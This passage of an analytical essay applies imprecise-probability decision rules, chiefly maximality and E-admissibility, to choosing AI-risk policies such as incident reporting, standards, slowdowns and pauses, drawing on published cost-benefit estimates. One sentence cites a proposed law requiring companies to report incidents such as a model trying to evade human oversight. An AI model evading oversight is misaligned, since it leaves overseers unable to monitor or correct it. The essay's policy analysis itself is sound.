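| Reporting or long pause | 25.7% |
| Partial slowdown or long pause | 37.5% |
| Standards or long pause | 40% |
| Standards or partial slowdown | 43.75% |

Every one of these thresholds lies between 0.1% and 90%, so no policy in the table is better than another throughout the range.

The thresholds are also higher than the policies' break-even probabilities. Standards break even at 5%, but reporting is still the better choice at 6%. The pause breaks even at 22.5%, but it is better than standards only above 40%. Showing that a pause is better than doing nothing therefore does not show that a legislature should prefer it to a cheaper policy.

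Maximality keeps the partial slowdown even though, at every value of p, at least one other policy is better. Standards are better than the slowdown below 43.75% and the pause is better above 37.5%, but neither is better across the whole range. E-admissibility, the rule in the next section, excludes the slowdown. Among the other policies, reporting is best below 6.65%, standards are best between 6.65% and 40%, and the pause is best above 40%.

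Troffaes also describes a cruder rule, interval dominance, which excludes an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. If the legislature does nothing, its expected loss lies between 1 and 900 units. With reporting, it lies between 0.95 and 810.05 units, including the cost of reporting. These intervals overlap, so interval dominance would permit doing nothing.

Maximality can permit both standards and the pause without implying that they are equally good. If you were exactly indifferent between them, making the pause one unit cheaper should make you choose it. But this only lowers the threshold from 40% to 39.75%, and the credal set still includes probabilities on both sides. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that this is an attraction of the rule. When the probabilities in the credal set favor different options, a person's preference between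 those options is indeterminate, and maximality does not impose one.

### What a narrower range would change

Troffaes points out that removing members from a credal set never adds permitted options, and on this menu it often removes none. If years of research narrowed the range from 0.1%–90% to 1%–60%, the top would be 60 times the bottom instead of 900 times. All six thresholds would still be inside the range, though, so the same four policies would survive.

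Other changes to the range would help much more. If it were 0.1% to 39%, standards would be better than both the slowdown and the pause at every probability in the range, which would leave only reporting and standards. If it were 7% to 90%, standards would be better than reporting at every probability, which would rule out reporting.

The published ranges also rule out different policies. The AI experts' interquartile range from the 2022 tournament, 0.25% to 12%, leaves reporting and standards. The superforecasters' range, about zero to 1%, leaves reporting or doing nothing. The range of 32% to 81% that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's method gives for a fairly pessimistic person leaves standards, the slowdown and the pause. The experts' range shares reporting with the second range and standards with the third, so people who disagree widely about p can still have a policy in common, although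 the three ranges refer to different events.

Before paying for more research, a legislature should therefore ask whether the results could move the range across a threshold, and whether research on p is the best use of the money. If standards removed only 15% of the loss instead of 40%, the threshold between reporting and standards would rise from 6.65% to 39.9%, so testing how well standards work could matter as much as any improvement in the forecasts.

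### What small probabilities are worth

The menu's units are invented, but the bottom of the range is not trivial in real terms. With about 8 billion people in the world, a 0.1% chance that everyone dies means 8 million expected deaths, slightly more than the roughly 7 million known deaths from Covid-19. The comparison holds only on average, since the actual number would be either zero or 8 billion. A catastrophe that left everyone alive but powerless would need some other measure.

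US government agencies use the value of a statistical life to weigh expected deaths against costs. Economists estimate this value from the extra pay people demand for jobs with a slightly higher risk of death, or by asking people what they would pay to avoid such a risk. If a typical person would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 such people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

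Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume that the package would lower its probability over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American's chance of dying would fall by at least 0.055 points, which for 330 million Americans means an expected 181,500 lives saved. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. The package would cost less than $400 billion, so its benefits exceed its costs. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic, which would make the benefits over five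 times the costs. With less cautious assumptions about the value of life and discounting, the ratio is over 20.

The assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This clarifies the assumption but doesn't show that it is right. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 points. If the total risk were only 0.1%, the package would have to remove 62% of it to break even, which seems a lot to expect.

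The AI part of the package, which Shulman and Thornley expect to cost up to $10 billion over the decade, does better. If the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.1%, removing all of it would be worth $646 billion to Americans, so the spending would pay for itself by removing about 1.5% of the risk. At higher probabilities, it would need to remove a smaller share. Whether a policy passes also depends on whose lives the calculation includes. In one of their examples, a $1 trillion project that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition of countries that shared the cost.

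*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much a society should spend on reducing the risk if it will develop advanced AI anyway. The baseline assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and future generations are given no weight. Jones finds that the society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The best figure is 8.3% of GDP if the risk starts at 0.5%, and 23.2% if it starts at 2%. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the baseline figure to 29.5%.

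Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, drawing the risk uniformly from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. He told Stanford GSB (2026), his business school's magazine, that even a 1% probability justifies actions that are "economically large and meaningful".

The runs with zero spending matter for someone whose range starts at 0.1%. In Jones's model, any spending at all is worthwhile only if

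ξ × T × W > 1.

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years, and W is the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. At a risk of 0.1%, W is ten times smaller, the product is 0.3, and the best level of spending is zero. The break-even probability is about 0.33% by this approximate formula and about 0.24% without the approximation. A range of 0.1% to 90% includes probabilities above and below break-even, so it does not settle whether to spend money in the way that Jones models.

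This result differs from Shulman and Thornley's largely because Jones expects money to achieve less. In his baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, roughly a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume. Neither figure is based on measurements of what safety spending has achieved. Jones also treats all spending alike, so his model can't distinguish a cheap measure that works unusually well from one that wastes money.

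### A cheap measure and an expensive one

A 2024 US bill on reporting would have had NIST, the government's standards agency, develop a voluntary process for tracking AI security incidents. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2024) estimated that this would cost $3 million over five years, mainly for three employees. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuation, the bill would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe by about one in 200 million. If the risk is 0.1%, that is about 1/200,000 of the risk. In another estimate, CBO (2024) put the cost of voluntary guidelines for developing and assessing AI at $1 million.

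These figures cover only federal spending, and a compulsory scheme would cost companies money too. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would give AI companies seven days to notify the US Department of Commerce of certain dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to evade human oversight, according to the business news site PYMNTS. If complying cost $1 billion in total, the break-even reduction would be about 1 in 650,000, or 0.15% of a 0.1% risk. This is still a small reduction, though nobody has shown that incident reports would achieve it.

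The cost of a pause is much harder to find. Guthmann (2026) wrote in a September forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, that he had not seen great analysis of how much benefit would be lost. One attempt, the blog post *Financial costs of an AI pause* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), assumes that a pause would initially cut spending on AI training by 90%. Cheaper computing would offset some of this by increasing the use of existing models. Bayesian Investor expects interest rates of about 7% in 2029 under a pause and 11% without any regulation of AI, because markets would anticipate much slower growth with a pause.

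Most of the cost of a pause would be lost growth, and economists disagree about how much that would be. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), and by 2035 the gap between them approaches a quadrillion dollars. With American lives valued as before, a pause that removed 80% of the risk would break even at a probability of about 0.2% if it cost the United States $1 trillion, and about 19% if it cost $100 trillion.

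*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines the policy that gives up the most, which is never building transformative AI. It assumes that such AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year but carry a one-off risk of immediate extinction. Under these assumptions, building it is worthwhile only if the risk is below 0.28%. The threshold is so low partly because extra consumption benefits people less when they are already rich, so even enormous growth does not make up for a small chance of extinction. But the result depends heavily on the benefits AI would bring. Jones reports that in his earlier work, which assumed 10% growth, fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer. Both 0.28% and these larger risks fall between 0.1% and 90%, so that range does not settle whether to build transformative AI.

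### Must a policy help even if the risk is negligible?

Narayanan and Kapoor's test is stricter than requiring a break-even probability below 0.1%. They want governments to adopt policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Taken literally, this means a policy should do more good than harm even if the probability of catastrophe is zero or very close to it.

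Every policy on the example menu except doing nothing fails this test. At p = 0, reporting costs 0.05 units and prevents nothing. A smoke alarm fails too, because it is useless in a house that will never catch fire.

Real policies can pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test because they have benefits besides reducing the risk of catastrophe. Reports of AI incidents, for example, might expose fraud, leaks of personal data or faulty medical software. If a policy's other benefits are worth b, its break-even probability falls from c/(rL) to (c − b)/(rL), which is zero or less when b is at least as large as c. To pass, reporting would need only 0.05 units of other benefits, standards would need 20 and the pause would need 180. The test therefore checks whether a policy's ordinary benefits cover its cost, which doesn't require an estimate of p.

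Shulman and Thornley describe measures that would pass a test like this. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If better detection of new diseases and better protective equipment lowered the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points, they would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost. They would be worth funding even if no pandemic could kill billions.

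A government that adopts only such policies can defend them to citizens who think there is no danger, which matters if you accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view that states owe reasons to the people they restrict. But under this rule, the lowest estimate anyone might hold is enough to rule out a policy. A policy whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe would be rejected even if it cost almost nothing and everyone agreed that the risk was 5%.

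Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a 1% risk of billions of deaths, taken at face value, would justify increasing safety spending by orders of magnitude and considering a halt to AI development. The economists' models largely support this. At 1%, Jones would spend 15.8% of GDP a year on safety, and Growiec and Prettner would not build the technology. But Jones thinks we should probably spend much more, while Narayanan and Kapoor think no one should base such large decisions on a number with so little evidence behind it.

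On the example menu, a 1% risk justifies only reporting, which gains 0.95 units, while standards lose 16. How drastic the response should be therefore depends on what the drastic policies cost, and also on how large the loss is. If L includes everybody who might ever live, break-even probabilities fall almost to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. Shulman and Thornley also reject it as a basis for government policy, because it would impose burdens that voters would not accept. They count only what people alive today would pay to be safer, and still conclude that governments spend too little.

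In the first comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader asks whether governments shouldn't also make sure that their policies help if the risk is high, given that forecasts are so unreliable. If "help" means doing better than nothing, this requirement rules out no policy on the menu, because at 90% they all do, including the costly weak measure. If it means coming close to the best available policy, reporting does badly, because at 90% it is worth 450 units less than the pause. The pause does badly at 0.1%, where it is worth 179 units less than reporting. Standards fall less far behind at either end, but they are still about 20 units worse than reporting at 0.1% and 200 units worse than the pause at 90%.

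## Comparing several policies by maximality and E-admissibility

Of the four policies that maximality permits on the example menu, only the partial slowdown is not best at any probability between 0.1% and 90%. Decision theorists disagree about whether that is a reason to exclude it. The same question can arise on any menu with more than two options.

### Checking all the rivals at once

Maximality compares an option with its rivals one at a time. Option A survives if, for each rival B, A does at least as well as B on some member of the credal set. It can be a different member for each rival. E-admissibility demands a single member on which A does at least as well as all its rivals. In symbols, A is E-admissible if there is some p in the credal set such that

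E_p(A) ≥ E_p(B) for every B on the menu.

If the menu has only two options, the two rules always agree, because A has only one rival. With three options, A may do at least as well as one rival only when p is high, and at least as well as the other only when p is low. A then passes maximality but fails E-admissibility. Every E-admissible option is maximal, because at the value of p in the range where it is best, it does at least as well as every rival.

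Isaac Levi introduced E-admissibility in 1974. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, credits the term "maximal" to Amartya Sen's work on social choice. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) lists E-admissibility, maximality and Γ-maximin as the principal candidate rules for acting on a credal set.

### Six gambles on one coin

Troffaes compares the rules with a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%. You may take one of six gambles:

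| Gamble | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected value at 28% | At 70% | Strictest rule it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | E-admissibility |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 | E-admissibility |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | Interval dominance |

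Gamble 2 is best if the probability of heads is below 40%, gamble 3 is best between 40% and two-thirds, and gamble 1 is best above two-thirds. Only these three gambles are E-admissible.

Maximality also permits gamble 5. Gamble 2 is better than gamble 5 below 41.25% and gamble 3 is better above 35%, so gamble 5 is never best. But maximality rules out a gamble only if a single rival is better over the whole range, and neither gamble 2 nor gamble 3 is.

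Gamble 5 has some appeal because it pays the same whatever the coin does and has the highest minimum expected value of the six, which makes it the Γ-maximin choice. Troffaes points out, however, that you could do better by drawing lots, with a 20% chance of taking gamble 2 and an 80% chance of taking gamble 3. On average, this lottery pays 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 if the coin lands heads and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 if it lands tails. That is 0.05 more than gamble 5 pays, whatever the probability of heads.

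Maximality excludes gamble 6 because it is worse than gamble 1 whenever the probability of heads is below 75%, which holds across the whole range of probabilities. Interval dominance, which compares whole ranges of value, keeps gamble 6 because its highest value, 2.78, is above every other gamble's lowest. Interval dominance excludes only gamble 4, because its highest value is 2.30 and gamble 5 is always worth 2.35.

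### Why overlapping ranges of value mislead

Interval dominance in effect evaluates gamble 6 as if the coin lands heads 70% of the time and gamble 1 as if it lands heads 28% of the time. But both gambles use the same coin, so the right method is to subtract one expected value from the other at each probability of heads and then look at the range of the difference.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI policy. Suppose two versions of a long pause would have the same effect, worth anything from 0 to 700 units, but one costs 180 units and the other 170. Their net benefits range from −180 to 520 and from −170 to 530. These ranges overlap almost completely, but the cheaper version is better by 10 units however well pauses work. Uncertainty that affects both policies equally cancels when you compare them, so only uncertainty about how they differ can leave the comparison open.

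Another fault of interval dominance is that its verdict can depend on the baseline. On the example menu, it permits doing nothing if an analyst measures the policies by total expected loss. If the analyst instead measures them by net benefit compared with doing nothing, doing nothing scores exactly 0 and reporting scores 0.05 to 89.95. These ranges don't overlap, so the rule excludes doing nothing, even though the policies and the credal set are the same. Maximality and E-admissibility avoid this problem because they depend only on the differences between options at the same p.

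### The slowdown and a lottery that beats it

On the example menu, the partial slowdown is in the same position as gamble 5. It is better than standards only at probabilities above 43.75% and better than the pause only at probabilities below 37.5%, so it is never the best option and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality keeps it because no other policy is better at every probability in the range.

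Now suppose the legislature could draw lots, with a 60% chance of adopting standards and a 40% chance of adopting the pause. The average cost would be 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 180, or 84 units. The average share of the loss removed would be 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 80%, or 56%. The slowdown also removes 56% but costs 90, so the lottery is better by 6 units at every probability. Any lottery between the two policies that gives the pause a chance between 38% and 43% also beats the slowdown over the whole range of probabilities.

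When the probability p is 40%, standards and the pause are each worth 140 units, so any lottery between them is also worth 140, while the slowdown is worth 134. Changing the lottery's odds changes only how fast its value rises with p. At odds of 60 to 40, its value rises exactly as fast as the slowdown's, so the lottery is worth 6 units more than the slowdown at every probability.

Such a lottery exists whenever the credal set has no gaps and includes its own boundary, as a range from 0.1% to 90% inclusive does. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that if an option is not best under any member of such a set, some lottery over the options that are best under at least one member has a higher expected value under every member.

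### The argument for E-admissibility

The theorem becomes an argument for E-admissibility when combined with two premises. The first is that you should not choose an option if another available option has higher expected value on every member of the credal set. Supporters of maximality accept this, since it is their own rule. The second is that lotteries count as alternatives, and it has two versions.

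The stronger version assumes that lotteries over the options on a menu are themselves available. Levi reports that Walley thought this assumption reasonable. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) explains that maximality and E-admissibility keep the same options once the menu includes every lottery.

The weaker version applies even when nobody can draw lots. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane adopt it as an axiom in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*. It requires you to reject an option from the original menu if you would reject it after adding all the lotteries. By a theorem in *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020), the choice rules that satisfy this axiom, along with some basic conditions of coherence and continuity, are exactly those that apply E-admissibility to some credal set. *Indifference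 revised* instead drops the axiom because it conflicts with maximality.

Levi defends E-admissibility without lotteries. He thinks that menus containing every lottery are "the exception rather than the rule", and that if everyone always had them, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. He argues from the case of someone whose probability range for an event is 0 to 1, and who can bet on it, bet against it or refuse to bet. In one version, a winning bet gains $55 and a losing bet costs $45. Betting on the event is then better than refusing for anyone who gives it more than a 45% chance, and betting against it is better than refusing for anyone who gives it less than 55%, so refusing is never best. In the other version, a winning bet gains $45 and a losing one costs $55, and refusing is best for anyone between 45% and 55%.

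Maximality permits all three choices in both versions, because neither bet is better than refusing across the whole range. Levi objects that this ignores relevant information. In the version with the better odds, refusing is a mistake under every probability in the credal set, and only the choice of bet depends on which probability is used. The same objection applies to a legislator who chooses the slowdown, since under every probability she considers reasonable, either standards or the pause would be better.

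The slowdown does not have the highest expected value at any probability from 0.1% to 90%. Averaging over these probabilities, with any weights, doesn't change this, because the average is another probability in the same range. The slowdown is therefore unlike a light jacket packed for a place that will be either hot or cold. Shorts or a heavy coat will turn out to have been better than the jacket, but the jacket is best on average, given a reasonable chance of each kind of weather. Someone who prefers the slowdown must care about something besides expected value, such as not falling too far behind the best policy whichever probability is right.

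Levi's argument is weaker if the credal set has gaps. He requires the set to include everything between its members, but a legislature might build its set from a few expert estimates and forget to include the probabilities between them. Suppose the set included only 0.1% and 90%. Reporting is best at 0.1% and the pause is best at 90%, so E-admissibility would exclude standards, although no lottery between reporting and the pause is better than standards at both probabilities. Maximality would still permit standards. The remedy is to add the probabilities in between, since someone who finds both 0.1% and 90% reasonable has little reason to call 10% unreasonable.

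De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, later examine Seidenfeld's requirement that nobody should pay to learn something irrelevant to the choice at hand. They illustrate it with a patient in Brussels whose treatment depends on the weather at the South Pole. They show that the requirement has very strong consequences and might be used to argue for E-admissibility.

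The example menu shows how badly maximality can violate this requirement. Suppose only standards and the pause are available, and a contractor offers to choose between them by tossing a fair coin, for a fee. Before the fee, the toss is worth the average of the two policies, which is more than standards are worth above a probability of 40% and more than the pause is worth below it. Maximality therefore permits the legislature to pay the contractor a fee as high as 79 units. E-admissibility forbids any fee, because the average of two policies is never worth more than the better one.

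### The argument for maximality

In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015), the philosopher Seamus Bradley agrees that an option is unacceptable if another is better on every member of the credal set, but he denies that E-admissibility improves on this rule. His main premise against E-admissibility is union consistency, the principle that if you may choose an option from each of two menus, you may also choose it when the menus are combined. If you would choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, you should be willing to choose steak when the restaurant has all three.

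E-admissibility breaks this principle. It permits a legislature to adopt the slowdown when the only alternative is standards, and when the only alternative is the pause, but not when all three policies are available.

Bradley also rejects the axiom about lotteries. He asks why, when you are choosing among certain options, it should matter that one of them would be unacceptable on a larger menu that you don't have. He thinks the real weakness of maximality is that it permits options that are almost always bad, and that E-admissibility doesn't fix this. Suppose a coin could have any bias, and you can have either a pound if the next toss lands heads, or a penny for certain plus a pound if the next ten tosses all land heads. For a fair coin, the first option is worth 50 pence and the second about 1.1 pence. But if the coin always lands heads, or never does, the second is better by a penny, so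 both rules permit it.

Bradley concludes that maximality is necessary but not sufficient for a rational choice. He compares this kind of rule to the way a vegetarian reads a menu, crossing off the meat dishes but not assuming the rest are all equally good.

Union consistency is less compelling for a credal set than for a single credence. Somebody with one credence who finds the slowdown at least as good as standards, and at least as good as the pause, must rank it best or tied for best among the three. With a credal set, the slowdown is permissible against standards because of probabilities above 43.75%, and permissible against the pause because of probabilities below 37.5%. Union consistency combines these results as if one probability supported both, but none does. Levi accepts violations of union consistency for this kind of reason.

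Bradley himself argues similarly elsewhere, when he rejects the principle that if a new option rules out one of the options you were allowed to choose, it must rule out all of them. He says this principle assumes a single scale of value, while options can be good in different ways, as when a car beats a rival in a race but loses in traffic. A supporter of E-admissibility can say much the same about union consistency.

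His objection to the lottery axiom is harder to answer. If a legislature cannot draw lots, it cannot adopt the lottery that would beat the slowdown. Levi's argument remains, and many people will find it sufficient. The disagreement is also smaller than it seems, because Bradley treats maximality only as a minimum requirement. He can accept a legislature's decision to drop the slowdown while denying that rationality requires it.

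### Whether a government can use a lottery

Governments sometimes draw lots to allocate military service, visas or school places. These lotteries determine which people a policy applies to, after a legislature has chosen it. A lottery between standards and a pause would determine the policy itself, and the result would apply to everyone.

If states owe reasons to the people they restrict, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a company that has to stop training its models could fairly object that the reason was a random draw. The legislature might also reverse the result, since members who put the risk at 5% would have the same reasons to repeal a pause after the draw as they had to oppose it before. The lottery is worth its average of 56% of the loss for 84 units only if the legislature keeps to the result.

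A third, weaker complaint is that the legislature draws only once and so never gets the average outcome. A catastrophe also happens at most once, so anyone who uses expected values for AI policy has already accepted averages over events that will not repeat.

A legislature might instead mix the policies themselves. It could pause 40% of companies and apply standards to the others, but this would probably remove less than 56% of the loss, because a single company that carries on could cause a catastrophe. It could also impose a pause for 40% of the planned time and standards afterwards. That might remove more or less than 56%, depending on whether the early years are the dangerous ones. Unlike a lottery, a mixture does not simply average the policies' costs and effects, so someone has to assess each mixture as a new policy. If a mixture removed 56% of the loss for less than 90 units, it would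 be better than the slowdown at every probability, and maximality would exclude the slowdown too.

How much the dispute matters for these policies depends on how accurate the costs are. If the slowdown cost 84 units instead of 90, it would tie with standards and the pause at a probability of 40%, and E-admissibility would permit it. Few estimates of an AI policy's cost are accurate to within 7%. The case against the costly weak measure is much more secure, because reporting does the same job at a tiny fraction of the cost.

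Jansen and colleagues propose a rule between maximality and E-admissibility that allows near misses of this kind. An option passes if, for each rival, some member of the credal set makes it at least as good as that rival, and the members used are close enough to one another. The person deciding chooses how close. The slowdown is at least as good as standards at probabilities of 43.75% or more, and at least as good as the pause at 37.5% or less, so it passes if the legislature tolerates a gap of 6.25 percentage points.

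### Working out the results for a larger menu

If the only two states are catastrophe and no catastrophe, a legislature can find the E-admissible policies by hand. It plots each policy's expected value as a straight line against p, and a policy is E-admissible if its line is the highest, or tied for highest, somewhere in the range. A legislature that distinguished extinction, loss of control and mass deaths would need a probability for each and would have to use a computer.

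For n options, interval dominance requires the lowest and highest expected value of each, or 2n calculations. Maximality requires the lowest difference in expected value for each ordered pair, or n² − n calculations. For the six policies on the example menu, interval dominance takes 12 calculations and maximality takes 30. Troffaes suggests starting with interval dominance when the menu is long, because it is quick and never excludes an option that maximality would keep.

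E-admissibility requires only one calculation per option, though each is larger. Each is a linear program, a problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions. Here the numbers are probabilities, which must lie in the credal set and make the option do at least as well as every rival. For the slowdown, the conditions include p ≥ 43.75% and p ≤ 37.5%, so there is no solution. For standards, any p from 6.65% to 40% is a solution.

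*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), about the related problem of valuing further research, recommends settling on a decision rule before seeing any results. The advice also applies to the example menu. Otherwise, legislators could choose whichever rule suits the view they already hold, since maximality keeps the slowdown and E-admissibility excludes it.

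## Testing whether a policy might raise the risk

In the example menu, only p is uncertain, and no policy makes catastrophe more likely. Real policies can backfire. For example, a company that must report dangerous incidents has a reason to stop looking for them, and a regulator that collects the reports might leak them to someone who wants to copy an incident. Doubt about whether a policy helps or harms can make it harder to choose a policy than a 900-fold range for p does.

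### How large the chance of harm can be

Incident reporting beats doing nothing over the whole range of 0.1% to 90%, because changing p within it changes the size of the benefit but never turns it into a harm. Now suppose the legislature knows that p is exactly 10%, so the expected loss is 100 units, but reporting could do anything from raising that risk by 1% (to 10.1%) to cutting it by 10% (to 9%). After the cost of 0.05 units, its net benefit could be as low as

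100 × (−0.01) − 0.05 = −1.05

or as high as

100 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 9.95.

Reporting no longer does better than doing nothing under every member of the credal set, so maximality permits doing nothing again. The legislature already knows p, so more research on p could not help. It would need evidence that reporting cuts the risk by more than 0.05%.

The legislature can recover a verdict if it can say something about how likely harm is. Suppose reporting will either cut the risk by 10% or raise it by 10%, and let q be the chance that it raises it. On average, reporting then removes 0.1(1 − q) − 0.1q of the loss, which is 0.1(1 − 2q), and its net benefit is

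1,000 × p × 0.1(1 − 2q) − 0.05 = 100p(1 − 2q) − 0.05.

At a probability of 0.1%, this is positive only if q, the chance of harm, is below 25%. At higher probabilities the cost matters less, and reporting is worth having even if q is close to 50%. So if the credal set pairs every p from 0.1% to 90% with every q that the legislature thinks reasonable, reporting beats doing nothing only if every one of those q's is below 25%. Legislators don't have to agree on a figure to pass this test, so one can say 1% and another 20%.

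The test assumes that the harm shrinks along with p, since a 10% rise in a 0.1% risk adds only 0.01 percentage points. Some harms would not shrink. A policy might cause a catastrophe in a world that would otherwise have been safe, and if p is small, almost every world is safe. Suppose reporting prevents a tenth of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, and has a chance h of causing one where there would have been none. Its net benefit is then

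1,000 × (0.1p − h(1 − p)) − 0.05.

For reporting to be better than doing nothing, q or h has to be below these limits:

| Probability of catastrophe if the legislature does nothing | Limit on q, the chance that reporting raises the risk by 10% instead of cutting it by 10% | Limit on h, the chance that reporting causes a catastrophe in a safe world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 47.5% | 0.096% |
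| 10% | 49.75% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 49.97% | 90% |

At the bottom of the range, the limit on h is about 1 in 20,000, and no study of a reporting scheme could show that its chance of causing a catastrophe is lower than that. People who think AI is probably safe therefore have the most reason to worry about what a precaution might cause. This is why it makes sense for Narayanan and Kapoor to distrust high estimates of the danger and also think that restrictions would probably increase it.

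### Estimating the probability and the effect together

A legislature can't apply these tests with separate ranges for p and q, because the result depends on which values go together. Suppose its credal set has two members, one with p = 0.1% and q = 20%, and the other with p = 90% and q = 45%. Reporting is worth 0.01 units under the first and 8.95 under the second, so it beats doing nothing under both. Pairing 0.1% with 45% and 90% with 20% leaves both ranges unchanged, but reporting is then worth −0.04 and 53.95, so it no longer beats doing nothing under both members.

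Such connections are common in people's views about AI. Someone might think catastrophe is likely because companies are racing, and for the same reason think a rule binding only some of them would do harm. Someone else might think that powerful AI is far off and that a law written today would mostly entrench the largest companies.

The connection also matters within a single member. Suppose a legislator thinks there are two equally likely worlds, one with a 19% risk and one with a 1% risk, so her overall probability of catastrophe is 10%. She also thinks that reporting would cut the risk by a tenth in one of these worlds and raise it by a tenth in the other, so q is 50%. If she multiplies the averages, the benefit and harm cancel, and reporting is worth −0.05 units, which is its cost. But reporting is worth 8.95 units if it cuts the risk in the 19% world, because the overall risk falls from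 10% to 9.1%, and −9.05 units if it raises the risk there.

To check whether a policy might raise the risk, an analyst can ask each expert for the probability of catastrophe with the policy and without it. Subtracting the probability with the policy from the probability without it, then multiplying by the loss, gives the expected benefit. Most surveys, including those behind the published ranges, collect only one of the two probabilities.

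### Cluelessness about indirect effects

Some philosophers think that doubt about whether an act will do good or harm affects almost everything people do. Mogensen retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a cathedral music director in Passau who said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that the consequences of any act may spread like this for as long as history lasts. If so, a person who wants to do the most good has almost no idea which act will achieve that.

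In 2016, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness. In simple cases, there is no reason to think that the unforeseeable effects favour one option over another. Someone who could save a drowning boy has no more reason to fear that he will become a tyrant than to hope that he will stop one, so these possibilities cancel out and the rescuer should jump in. In complex cases, there are real reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. A legislator considering a pause in AI development has some reason to expect that it would lower the risk and some to expect that it would raise it, and she can't assume that these reasons are equally strong.

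Mogensen builds his argument on Greaves's example of complex cluelessness, a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves a child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to grant a critically ill child's wish. Most people who want their money to do as much good as possible would choose the nets.

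Mogensen begins with the premise that the long-run effects of the two donations matter far more than the immediate ones. He cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, because so many people could live in the future. Saving children from malaria presumably changes the risk of extinction a little, through its effects on population, economic growth and the environment, and even a tiny change would outweigh the lives saved now.

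His next premise is that nobody can say which direction these effects go. Some studies find that lower child mortality reduces births enough to offset the lives saved, and others find that it doesn't. It is also unclear whether a larger population is good, since it puts more strain on nature but may produce more inventions. Mogensen thinks this evidence is too ambiguous to justify a single probability distribution. A reasonable credal set would be wide enough to include at least one distribution on which the wishes have a higher expected value than the nets.

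The last premise is maximality. Because the members disagree, neither donation is better, so a person who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer either the nets or the wishes. Mogensen argues that maximality is too plausible to rule out, but he does not claim to have proved it.

The weakest premise is the one about the spread of the credal set, which Mogensen says rests largely on intuition. It can't be proved by requiring a person's range to cover every chance that the evidence leaves open, because the philosopher James Joyce has a counterexample to that rule. Suppose someone draws a coin from an urn in which every coin biased towards one side is matched by another equally biased towards the other. The chance of heads could be almost anything, yet your credence in heads should be exactly 0.5. Similarly, a legislature judging an AI policy could ignore the ways in which reporting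 might backfire if it knew that each was matched by an equally likely and equally large unexpected benefit. Legislatures seldom have evidence of that kind.

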